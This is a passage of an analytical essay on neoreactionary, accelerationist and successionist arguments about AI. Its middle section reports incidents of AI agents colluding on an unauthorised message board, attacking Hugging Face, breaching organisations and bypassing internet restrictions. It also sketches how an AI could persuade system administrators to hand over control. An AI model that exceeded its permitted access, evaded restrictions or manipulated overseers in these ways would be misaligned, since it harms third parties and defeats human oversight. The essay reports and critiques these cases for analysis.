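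Thought alone can prove a theorem, but it can't supply missing measurements, and a new drug or weapon has to work in the physical world. A LessWrong reader thought AlphaFold showed that machines could do things humans could not, while Yarvin thought it showed their limits. Both views have some merit. AlphaFold found a pattern that people had missed despite decades of trying, but it learned that pattern from protein structures that people had spent those decades measuring. An AI that needed a thousand experiments would need laboratories and time, which would give people a chance to notice what it was doing.

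### Persuading the administrator

In his argument about the administrator, Yarvin is right that there are things no message, however clever, could get a particular person to do. But his argument matters only if human persuaders have already come close to that limit.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did. When asking people to donate real money, the AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers. The paper is a preprint by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford. Its donation result is stronger evidence than a survey of opinions because donors gave up money they could have kept.

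The experiment is still far from Yarvin's case, because giving money to a good cause is ordinary, while an administrator who hands over control of a company's servers could be sacked for it. The administrator may also have colleagues to consult and a manager who would notice. The experiment shows that an AI can be much more persuasive than experts when the request is a normal one, but it does not show how far an AI can push somebody beyond that.

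An AI might not need to push any one person very far, though. If only one administrator in a thousand would agree to a bad request and the AI approaches 5,000 of them, the chance that all refuse is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 per cent. Yarvin could reply that someone would raise the alarm long before the five-thousandth message. That would depend on whether the messages looked strange, and a persuasive AI would be good at making them look normal.

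### Whether the collar holds

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

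The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI worked out on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. OpenAI had the code to the collar throughout, but for a week after the attack it didn't know it had a reason to use it. Yarvin partly anticipated this problem. He wrote that the smarter a program is, the blacker the box, but he didn't consider that its owner may not know when to punish it. He also didn't consider third parties such as Hugging Face, which suffered the attack and had no code to any collar.

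Other cases suggest that owners often fail to restrict their AI systems properly. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic had set up those tests incorrectly. Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Yarvin had said that restricting a system's access would be easy during training.

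Still, these incidents fit one part of his case fairly well. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and later paused much of its other work. The agents ran on chips that people had made and electricity that people paid for. An AI that operated without people would need power stations, chip factories and machines able to repair both, and no AI has any of these.

No one has yet shown an AI that keeps improving itself without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security (September 2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

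One LessWrong reader thought that Yarvin's balance of power would hold at first but weaken as AI became part of the economy and the government. A hospital could unplug all its computers tonight, but some patients might die. If people come to depend on AI in the same way, they will still be able to switch it off, but doing so will harm them more each year.

### What Yarvin says now

Yarvin talked about AI at length in an interview with the podcaster Peter McCormack, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in February. In 2022 he had mocked AIs that could barely multiply three-digit numbers. Now he says that AI "really works" and that he is ending coding by hand at his own company. He says Claude, Anthropic's model, does in two hours what would once have held up his programmers for a week, and he plans to use Claude in a family court case.

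He still holds part of his old view. He says he has to guide Claude closely when the work is new, and he thinks AI may plateau. He expects its effect will probably be enormous, like that of the Industrial Revolution, but far short of what a machine god would bring.

The danger Yarvin describes is unemployment. He compares AI to oil in a badly run country, where a handful of people can produce most of the wealth. Nobody needs the others, so they must get their living through politics instead of work. Spandrell feared something close to this in 2013. Yarvin doesn't expect the market to solve the problem, and he thinks a government should make sure that every healthy person has work that somebody needs.

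Yarvin would keep the new technology and ban the old. If nobody could make a shirt by machine, he says, shirts would cost $200 and millions of people could earn a living by making them. Customs officers would treat a container of factory-made shoes like cocaine, so that British cobblers could go on working by hand. Few advocates of AI safety have proposed such thorough control of technology. A state that could keep out every machine-made shoe could also inspect a few hundred data centres, so Yarvin's objection to AI safeguards has to be that they are unnecessary, not that governments can't enforce them.

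### Anissimov's demand for a purpose

Anissimov came to neoreaction from the side that wanted safeguards on AI. He had been media director of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. He later wrote *A Critique of Democracy: A Guide for Neoreactionaries* and ran a neoreactionary blog called More Right.

Anissimov's demand that the economy serve something beyond itself is consistent with his demand that intelligence do the same. A market rewards whatever sells, and an AI pursues whatever goal its training happened to give it. Neither process ensures that the result is good for anyone, so somebody has to decide what it is for and keep it to that purpose. On this question Anissimov was much closer to Yudkowsky than to Land.

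Neoreactionaries can have many reasons to want AI controlled. Those who value order, inherited customs and loyalty to a people have a lot to lose from an AI that gives them no weight. Nyan Sandwich's plan to capture Gnon came from a similar worry. A king could also halt a dangerous project much faster than a parliament, which might take years to pass a law.

The difficulty is deciding whose purposes the AI should serve. Yudkowsky wants it to serve humanity as a whole, and he would try to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This is a natural answer for someone who thinks everybody's wishes count. Neoreactionaries reject equality, so they have no obvious reason to give a peasant's wishes the same weight as a king's.

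A king with an obedient superintelligence would also escape the checks that neoreactionaries rely on. In Yarvin's scheme, a ruler has to treat residents well because they can leave, and he loses their work and rent if they do. A ruler whose machines do all the work would lose nothing when residents left, and if those machines could also defeat every other state, the residents would have nowhere to go. Making the machine obedient would then worsen the political problem, and Anissimov's principle that the economy must serve something higher leaves open who may decide what that is.

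### LessWrong and *Neoreaction a Basilisk*

Anissimov's career is one of several links between neoreaction and the rationalists, the online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking and AI. The community began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning that later became Robin Hanson's personal blog. Yudkowsky started LessWrong as an offshoot in 2009, according to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*. The name More Right is an obvious play on LessWrong.

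Elizabeth Sandifer, a critic of both groups, lists other connections in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016). Peter Thiel gave money to both Yarvin and Yudkowsky. Scott Alexander, whom Yudkowsky influenced heavily, wrote a sympathetic summary of neoreaction as well as his long rebuttal, and he appears in Land's novella *Phyl-Undhu* as Alex Scott. Sandifer also says that Yarvin used to comment on Overcoming Bias and that he attacks Yudkowsky with the passion of a former believer. Yarvin denies ever being a rationalist or spending time on any rationalist blog, which contradicts Sandifer's account unless he doesn't count Overcoming Bias as one.

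The number of rationalists who were sympathetic is harder to establish. Former members told Sandifer that a significant part of LessWrong was openly neoreactionary and that a larger part was willing to listen. The blogger behind The Scholar's Stage, writing about hostility to feminism in rationalist comment threads, said that feminists had always outnumbered neoreactionaries there. Neither gives a count. A blogger called nydwracu, who was active in both circles, remarked that perhaps a third of the rationalists had not blocked him, which suggests that most did not want to interact with him.

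Sandifer says that Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary, explicitly repudiates the philosophy, and is hostile to its worst beliefs. She had to say so because he is one of the three main characters, with Yarvin and Land, in her book *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (Eruditorum Press). The title refers to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted on LessWrong in 2010. It imagines a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help build it, so that merely hearing the idea puts a person in danger. The thought experiment became famous because Yudkowsky shut down the discussion of it.

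Before the book came out, nydwracu and others accused Sandifer of smearing the rationalists by association, and Yudkowsky was also worried about this. She replied that a book can discuss several people without claiming that they agree. Hers also discusses Frantz Fanon, the anti-colonial writer, which doesn't imply that Land is black. She distinguishes the neoreactionary movement proper from the broader rationalist one, admits that Yudkowsky doesn't believe in the Basilisk and that it frightened few people, and calls him one of the good guys. This is a fair defence of the text, but a reader who saw only the title could easily associate the rationalists with neoreaction, as Yudkowsky feared.

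Sandifer was much less fair to Eliezer Yudkowsky's subject, the danger of AI. She called him a crackpot with no significant achievements in AI, and cited a finding by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations to his institute would probably harm its own cause. GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky had published detailed objections to the institute's arguments in 2012, but by 2022 he had changed his mind and was writing a series of essays to explain the danger of AI to the public. Sandifer detests Yarvin's politics, but he too treats the fear of AI as a kind of religion.

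## The argument from thermodynamics

Yarvin dismisses the danger of AI because he expects machines to stay weak. The founders of effective accelerationism expect them to become enormously powerful, and they argue from physics that people should hurry this along. Guillaume Verdon (Beff Jezos) and Bayeslord set out the argument in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that they posted on Substack. In order, it runs like this:

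1. Physics favours matter that captures free energy and turns it into entropy.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all cases of this.
3. People should follow this tendency, the "will of the universe".
4. So they should speed up progress towards machine intelligence.

The second premise covers evolution, intelligence and capitalism. When a cell copies itself, two cells burn fuel instead of one, so Verdon and Bayeslord regard evolution as a special case of the first premise. They think intelligence does the same thing faster, because an animal that notices patterns can find food now instead of waiting for its descendants to evolve better teeth. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources and, like Land, consider capitalism a form of intelligence.

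Some of the talk about thermodynamics is a joke. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (December 2023), Verdon says members talk about thermodynamics as their god, and that part of the fun is leaving outsiders unsure whether they mean it. But he has a doctorate in quantum machine learning and has repeated the physical claims seriously for years, so they are worth checking carefully.

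### Entropy and free energy

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside. If you toss a hundred coins, only one arrangement is all heads, while about 10²⁹ arrangements have exactly fifty heads. Anyone who keeps shaking the tray will therefore see roughly half heads nearly every time. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula is

S = k ln W

where S is the entropy, W is the number of arrangements, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, a tiny number that converts the result into ordinary units. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. The reason is the same as with the coins, since there are vastly more disordered arrangements than ordered ones.

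Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. For a system at a steady temperature T, it is

F = E − TS

where E is the total energy. When petrol burns in an engine, no energy disappears, but nobody can drive a car on the warm exhaust. The engine has used up free energy, and the entropy of the world has gone up. Physicists call this dissipation.

Verdon and Bayeslord are right that every living thing has to dissipate energy. A cat, for example, keeps its body in order by eating food rich in free energy and giving off heat, which raises the entropy of its surroundings more than enough to offset the order inside it.

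### Forwards and backwards

In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published a relation that holds even for systems far from equilibrium. It compares a process with the same process running backwards:

P(σ) / P′(−σ) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy that the process produces, in units of k. P(σ) is the probability of producing that amount, P′(−σ) is the probability that the reversed process uses up the same amount, and e is about 2.718. If nothing drives the system from outside and its surroundings stay at temperature T, there is a simpler relation for each single step:

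π(x→y) / π(y→x) = e^(Q/kT)

The left side is the chance that a system in the exact state x ends up in the exact state y after a given time, divided by the chance of the reverse change. Q is the heat the system gives off during the change from x to y. If Q is ten times kT, that change is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This is why a film of a breaking egg looks wrong when played backwards.

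Verdon and Bayeslord conclude from this kind of physics that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. But the exponential in the physics compares the likelihood of a change with that of its reverse, not the likelihood of one future with that of another. Suppose a molecule can change into shape B, giving off 5kT of heat, or into shape C, giving off 20kT. The change to B is then 148 times as likely as the change back, and the change to C about 485 million times as likely as the change back. Whether the molecule turns into B or C also depends on how quickly each change happens. If B usually takes a second and C usually takes a million years, the molecule will almost certainly turn into B first.

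Given unlimited time, the molecule would reach C and mostly stay there, because C is so hard to leave. But a system that has had unlimited time is at equilibrium, where no free energy is left and nothing can live. The formula does predict which state will dominate in that case, but an accelerationist would hardly want to reach equilibrium sooner.

### England's minimum

The founding text credits its account of life to Jeremy England, a physicist then at MIT. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, a 2012 preprint published in a journal in 2013, England applied the relation between a process and its reverse to living things.

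Take a flask that contains one bacterium and plenty of food. Twenty minutes later it will almost certainly contain two. In principle the reverse could happen, with one of the two falling apart into exactly the food and gases it came from. England groups together all the exact states that a biologist would describe as "one bacterium", does the same for "two bacteria", and averages over every path from one group to the other. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so the equation for single steps becomes an inequality for whole bacteria. In the form that he published in 2013, it is

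Q/kT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Q is now the average heat from making one copy, and Δs is the change in entropy inside the flask, in units of k. The left side is therefore the total entropy that making one copy produces. On the right, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into its original ingredients. If a replicator makes a copy every hour, and a copy reverts about once in a thousand hours, then g/δ is 1,000 and making each copy must produce at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9, units of entropy.

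This is only a minimum. A flight from London to Sydney also needs a minimum amount of fuel, but wasting extra fuel doesn't make it arrive sooner. Similarly, a replicator that dissipates more heat may grow faster, or it may just be wasteful. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), a commentary that otherwise takes England's physics seriously, says only that such a replicator has the "potential" to grow faster.

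England's own examples tend to count against e/acc's argument. In the preprint he calculates that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat, and he is impressed by how little it wastes. For a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour and takes about four years to fall apart, the minimum is 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that builds it supplies about 10. DNA lasts roughly 30 million years, so copying it at the same speed would require at least 16, which the reaction can't supply. England thinks this fits the view that life began with RNA, which can copy itself with less dissipation.

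Even the minimum may be of little use to biologists. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extends England's reasoning from one replicator to a population of n and finds that the minimum becomes ln(g/δ) + ln n, which grows without limit as the population grows. But the entropy from building one more copy depends only on the replicator, apart from a small correction for crowding. So a real replicator can't both copy itself and turn back into its ingredients at steady rates.

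Bacteria die and leave waste, and no general law links the speed of that process to the speed of copying. Kolchinsky uses the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about one in 2,000 per generation, and gets a minimum of 7.6 units. The real figure is about 330 billion, so the minimum is far too low to be a meaningful constraint.

### What England thinks follows

Verdon could say that he relies less on the inequality than on "dissipative adaptation", England's later theory about matter continually driven by an outside source of energy, such as light or shaking. This fits the founding text better, since that text uses the term. In that later work, England did compare two outcomes from the same starting point, and he found that how a system absorbs and dissipates energy along the way can affect which outcome is more likely.

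But dissipation is only one of several factors. The energy of the final state and how easily the system can move between states also matter, so more dissipation makes an outcome more likely only if the other factors are about equal. The theory also concerns energy that a system absorbed in the past. When a singer shatters a wineglass, the glass absorbs a lot of energy from the note before it breaks, and the fragments then absorb hardly any. In 2021 England and several colleagues published experiments on a group of small robots with flapping arms. The robots spent most of their time in arrangements where their own flapping jostled them least, so a driven system can also settle into a quiet state.

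England has been careful about drawing larger conclusions from his work. In the preprint he says that a physicist can't attribute any more agency to the atoms of a bacterium than to the atoms of the sugar it eats, and that "self-replication" exists only once an observer decides what counts as a copy. This gives little basis for attributing a will to the universe. When Dan Brown's 2017 novel *Origin* used his work as an argument against God, England, who is an Orthodox Jew, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that physics could prove no such thing. Anyone who infers a cosmic purpose from the same equations makes a similarly unsupported inference, though England wasn't writing about e/acc.

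### Candles and black holes

A library book and the oxygen around it hold a good deal of free energy, and burning the book would raise the entropy of the world. Yet books last for centuries, because their molecules must first get over an energy barrier, which is why lighting one takes a match. That barrier determines whether and when a book burns, and nobody can calculate it from the free energy of the paper and the ash. Thermodynamics covers which way a reaction can go, while its speed is the subject of a separate field, kinetics. An argument for acceleration is about speed, so it needs a kinetics of civilisation, which no one has worked out.

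Verdon's favourite illustration is that people produce far more heat than a rock of the same mass. This is true, and people even produce several thousand times as much heat per kilogram as the Sun. But a candle gives off about 80 watts from perhaps 50 grams of wax, roughly a thousand times as much per kilogram as a human body. Similarly, setting fire to the world's oil wells would turn the oil into entropy faster and more directly than building refineries, universities and chip factories.

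Life contributes almost nothing to the entropy of the universe, so if the universe had a goal of raising entropy, black holes would serve it far better than life. Chas Egan and Charles Lineweaver estimated in 2010 that the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies account for nearly all the entropy of the observable universe, about 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ in units of Boltzmann's constant. Everything that isn't a black hole, including all the stars and the light left over from the Big Bang, comes to less than 10⁹⁰. Crushing the Sun into a black hole would raise its entropy by a factor of about 10¹⁹.

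The LessWrong post *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate* describes an exchange in which Leahy, who campaigns for AI safety, remarked that e/acc was evidently not about maximising entropy, and Verdon replied that it was about maximising free energy. Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the false vacuum. (Some physicists suspect that empty space is not in its lowest energy state, and that a drop to a lower one would release enough energy to destroy everything.) The blogger thought the question was in bad faith. It was certainly a debater's trick, since Verdon wants a civilisation to capture free energy and live on it.

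However, the second law of thermodynamics no longer supports his argument once he makes this correction. The law guarantees that total entropy will tend to rise, but no law guarantees that the amount of free energy controlled by intelligent beings will rise. That amount has risen on Earth for the past few centuries, and it falls when a civilisation collapses. Both outcomes are consistent with the second law.

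### Land and the refrigerator

Land, by contrast, defines intelligence by local order, which in physical terms is a local reduction of entropy. This is consistent with Verdon's physics, because reducing entropy in one place must increase it elsewhere, just as a refrigerator can't cool the milk without warming the kitchen.

Keeping the milk cold and warming the kitchen are very different goals, though. Someone who values the cold milk wants a refrigerator that uses as little electricity as possible, while someone who values the warm kitchen might as well leave the door open. Verdon's engineering work aims at efficiency. His company Extropic is trying to build chips that run AI on far less energy, and he admires the human brain because it needs only 20 watts. He could reply that if thinking takes less energy, there will be more of it, so total energy use will still rise. That may be right as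 economics, but it would mean that he values the thinking and that the heat is just a by-product.

### From what happens to what is good

Even if physics did favour machine intelligence, accelerationists would still have to show that people should help it along. David Hume complained around 1740 that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. An early commenter on the founding text made the same complaint. He imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because her death is the will of the universe, and spends the appointment explaining how the nitrogen in her body will feed younger living things. No one would find the doctor persuasive, even though his chemistry is correct.

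Verdon is fairly open about the extra step. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that thermodynamic adaptation made us, then added "that process is good and we should keep it going", which he called the core thesis of e/acc. This value judgement is a separate premise and needs its own argument. He argues, roughly from gratitude, that we have a responsibility to extend the process because it brought us here. But many people exist only because a war brought their grandparents together, and they have no duty to start another war. The same process also produced smallpox, and people don't consider it ungrateful to have eradicated the disease.

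He reasons similarly about ageing. He said in a 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that people would already be immortal if living forever were "evolutionarily optimal". By that reasoning, people would already have silicon brains if they were a good idea. He doesn't draw this conclusion, and he says he supports research on longer lives, so in practice he chooses which of evolution's results to accept.

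Another difficulty with following the will of the universe is that nobody can do otherwise. People can follow a command only if they could also disobey it, and nobody can disobey the laws of thermodynamics. A laboratory that tests its model for six months obeys them as strictly as one that releases it tonight, and so do central planners and the members of a world government. Every choice people could make about AI is consistent with the second law, so the law gives them no reason to prefer one choice to another.

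### Zombies

The founding text addresses the fear that machines without consciousness might take over the universe. Verdon and Bayeslord write that there is no need to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, because these will be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. They suppose that consciousness appears naturally once an intelligence is large and layered enough, much as water freezes when it gets cold enough.

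Whether the machines would be conscious matters a great deal. Bostrom has described a future full of technological marvels but without conscious beings as a "Disneyland without children". Someone who would gladly hand the future to wiser and happier minds could still be appalled at handing it to machines that feel nothing.

In philosophy, a "zombie" is a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences. Such a zombie would have no thermodynamic disadvantage, because it would do everything its conscious twin does with the same atoms and energy. Selection for behaviour therefore couldn't favour either one. Verdon and Bayeslord must be making a weaker claim, that minds without consciousness will be less capable.

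They give no evidence for this, and by their own measure the record so far is discouraging. Plants hold about four-fifths of the carbon in living things and animals less than half a per cent, and plants, algae and bacteria capture nearly all the sunlight that life depends on. Chess programs have beaten the best humans since the 1990s, but hardly anyone thinks those programs are conscious.

Blindsight offers some evidence on the other side. People with this condition have damage to the part of the brain that handles vision. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they can often point to an object there when made to guess. They rarely do this unprompted, so perhaps awareness helps a brain act on what it has detected. But this would show at most that human brains need consciousness for some jobs. A computer might do the same jobs without it, just as aircraft fly without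 feathers.

In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), the Turing Church blogger agrees that people should align with the will of the universe, but expects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. If he is right, nobody can yet use thermodynamics to predict which machines will be conscious. Verdon now sounds less certain. He said on Manifold that whether machines are conscious is only just becoming a serious debate. He also said that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics, and that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of how likely a creature is to survive. If that is his view, it is hard to see why the claim in 2022 that the winners would be conscious should have reassured anybody.

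### Physics as a guide to what lasts

The best reply to these objections is to drop the claim that physics proves what is good and use physics as a guide to what survives. Whatever people value, they presumably want it to exist in future, and nothing can last long without free energy. On this reading, "accelerate or die", as Verdon now puts it, is practical advice that applies whatever people value.

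Verdon has moved some way in this direction. On Manifold he said much more about persistence than about producing entropy. He argued that the systems that last are the ones that get better at predicting their surroundings, which requires them to become smarter and capture more energy. He wants to maximise the "coherence time" of civilisation, roughly how long it holds together. But his March 2026 debate with Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, still included about twenty minutes on thermodynamics and entropy near the start (a16z crypto show, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, 2026). He also still makes the moral claim, presenting the framework as a way of deriving what is good from physics.

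He said he was preparing papers with researchers from the school of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who holds that living things act so as to minimise "free energy". Friston borrowed the term from physics, but he uses it to mean, roughly, an upper limit on how badly a creature's model of the world fits what it senses. A theory that creatures minimise this quantity doesn't by itself support maximising the capture of free energy in the physical sense. Critics of Friston have long asked why a creature that wants to avoid surprise wouldn't sit in a dark room until it starved. Friston replies that creatures like us expect food and light, and would find the dark room very surprising. This is a fair reply, but it explains why an animal keeps itself alive, not why it should want to colonise the galaxy.

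The practical advice is partly sound, because nothing lives without free energy, but using more of it doesn't always make a thing last longer. A star twenty times as heavy as the Sun burns tens of thousands of times as brightly but lasts only about ten million years, compared with ten billion for the Sun and trillions for the smallest stars. Yeast in a vat of grape juice multiplies as fast as it can until its own alcohol kills it.

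Verdon also needs a way to measure success, and he uses the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much power they command. In Carl Sagan's version the score is

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is the power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so it scores roughly 0.7, and a civilisation that used the whole output of the Sun would score a little over 2. The scale takes no account of what the power is for. A paperclip maximiser that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would score exactly as well as a civilisation of poets and physicists, so a person who really judged the future by this number would have no complaint about the paperclips. Even Land would complain.

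If persistence is the aim, safeguards look much better than Verdon suggests. In one of his examples, an asteroid destroys a stagnant Earth, whereas a faster civilisation would have learned to deflect it. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in a hundred million years, so delaying AI by six months adds a risk of about one in 200 million. If six months of testing lowered the chance that AI destroys civilisation by more than that, someone who cared only about persistence should insist on the tests.

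Verdon could object that wars, plagues and tyrannies threaten a slower world more than asteroids do. Suppose all these dangers together have a one in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation each year, and AI would remove them all. Delaying AI by six months for tests would then add a one in 2,000 chance of civilisation ending. The tests would still be worth the delay if they lowered the risk from AI from 2 per cent to 1.9, a reduction of one in 1,000. Someone might doubt that any test can do even that much, but thermodynamics doesn't help answer that question.

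His theory also gives people a reason to fear AI. On Manifold he accused people who fear AI of imagining that machines are greedy and self-interested like humans. Today's machines, he said, have little or no interest in their own survival. But a few minutes earlier he had said that every system tries to maximise its persistence, and that the ones that capture more free energy tend to win. If this is true of machines, competition will favour those with Omohundro's basic drives, which is what safety researchers worry about. Verdon grants that machines might start wanting to persist. He thinks people who threaten to unplug them would then provoke a war, and he hopes that humans and machines can live in symbiosis instead. But in biology symbiosis lasts only while both partners benefit, and his physics gives no reason to expect that machines would keep benefiting from us.

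## The argument that machines are humanity's rightful successors

Verdon hopes that people and machines will keep needing each other, but some people would be content for machines to continue without humans. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) reports that Faggella told Carson this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

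Successionists would all accept AI replacing humanity, but on different terms. An unconditional successionist thinks replacement is good as long as the machines are more intelligent than people, whatever their other traits. A conditional successionist thinks it is good only if the machines meet some standard, such as being conscious or wise. A resigned successionist thinks nobody can prevent it, so people should accept it gracefully.

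Many people combine these views. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable. It argues that these ideologies appeal to people because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and believing that the feared outcome is good relieves that pain. This may be why some people become successionists, but it doesn't show that successionism is false, because a comforting belief can also be true, such as the belief that vaccines work.

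### Mind children and artilects

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would match human intelligence within about fifty years. People already pass on languages, skills and stories without genes, and Moravec expected machines to take over this inheritance and carry it further than biological humans could. In later writing he advised people to give these machines, their "mind children", every advantage, and to bow out once they themselves could no longer contribute.

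Moravec thought people might be able to join the machines. In one passage, a robot surgeon reads a patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the skull is empty and the patient wakes up in a new body. Moravec argues that the patient has survived because a person is a pattern. Someone who thinks the simulation is only a copy would say that the surgeon has killed the patient and made a machine with his memories.

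Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent years trying to build artificial brains, gave a much darker account in *The Artilect War* (2005). An "artilect", or artificial intellect, would have trillions of times the capacity of a human brain. The people he calls Cosmists want to build one because it would be like creating a god, and they accept that it might exterminate humanity. Their opponents, the Terrans, want to prevent this, and because nobody could stop a finished artilect, they have to attack before the Cosmists finish. De Garis expects billions of people to die in the resulting war late this century. He counts himself a Cosmist, with misgivings, and has said he expects to die peacefully but fears for his grandchildren.

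The most eminent successionist today is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards by trial and error. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he quoted Moravec and told people to prepare for succession rather than resist it. He defended this view in Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, arguing that no government or organisation can decide the matter for all of humanity. He also argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

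Sutton concludes that either AI or AI-enhanced people will succeed us. He says we can choose to see the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified. A few months later, in *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace the change with courage and to avoid centralised control based on fear. But he told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, and that he wanted change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

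### What Page said to Musk

In April 2026 Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a speciesist. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk dated the conversation to 2015. According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

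Musk had reasons to tell the story this way, since he was asking for more than $150 billion in damages and wanted the jury to believe that he had helped to found OpenAI to protect humanity. OpenAI's lawyer told them that he had simply lost a power struggle. However, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Musk and Page argue at a party, had already described the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and he confirms that Page used the word. In his account, Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought the result would almost certainly be good if people left digital minds free. Tegmark's account is decent evidence that Page made the charge, but only Musk says that Page was content for everyone to die.

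Musk has since said something similar. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes a post of 5 October 2026 in which Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main system. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, though the post doesn't specify what should happen to people afterwards.

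### Faggella's standard and e/acc's lack of one

Faggella is the clearest conditional successionist. In the podcast series that includes *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, he asks researchers which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. In his own essays, he says a worthy successor must be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities of its own. He told the symposium that consciousness may be the rarest thing in the universe and that humanity is a torch carrying the flame. He thinks people should let machines carry that flame further if they can.

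In a torch metaphor, the torch matters only because it carries the flame. But people don't carry their consciousness on behalf of someone else, and when a person dies, their experience doesn't pass to a successor. Faggella could correctly reply that the same is true whenever one generation follows another, but parents don't usually regard their own deaths as the point of having children.

The founders of effective accelerationism ask much less of a successor. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and they expect people to one day regard a strong attachment to the human form much as we now regard the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that humans would never have appeared if every species had feared evolutionary forks. However, a fork leaves two branches, as it did when the ancestors of humans and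 chimpanzees separated, so someone can welcome the new branch without wanting the old one to end. Neanderthals would also have had good reason to fear us, even though we benefited from the fork.

Of these people, only Land and the e/acc founders call themselves accelerationists. Land welcomes Pythia without asking whether it would be happy or kind. Moravec made forecasts, and de Garis wanted the public to argue about artilects before anyone could build them. Sutton shares e/acc's dislike of central control but mostly talks about succession over the long run. Faggella has called for international governance of the most powerful AI, and TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that he favors "the right amount" of regulation.

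### The argument in four steps

These writers share an argument that none of them puts in quite this form:

1. What makes a life matter is the mind that lives it, not its species.
2. Machines could have minds, with more of whatever makes a mind matter.
3. So to prefer humans to such machines is a prejudice.
4. So nothing of value is lost if such machines replace humanity.

Most people accept something like the first premise. It would be wrong to torture a friendly alien, even though it would be less closely related to us than any living thing on Earth. But minds are not interchangeable. Parents who lost a daughter would still feel the loss if someone gave them a happier and cleverer girl, because they loved that particular child. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have good reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something better.

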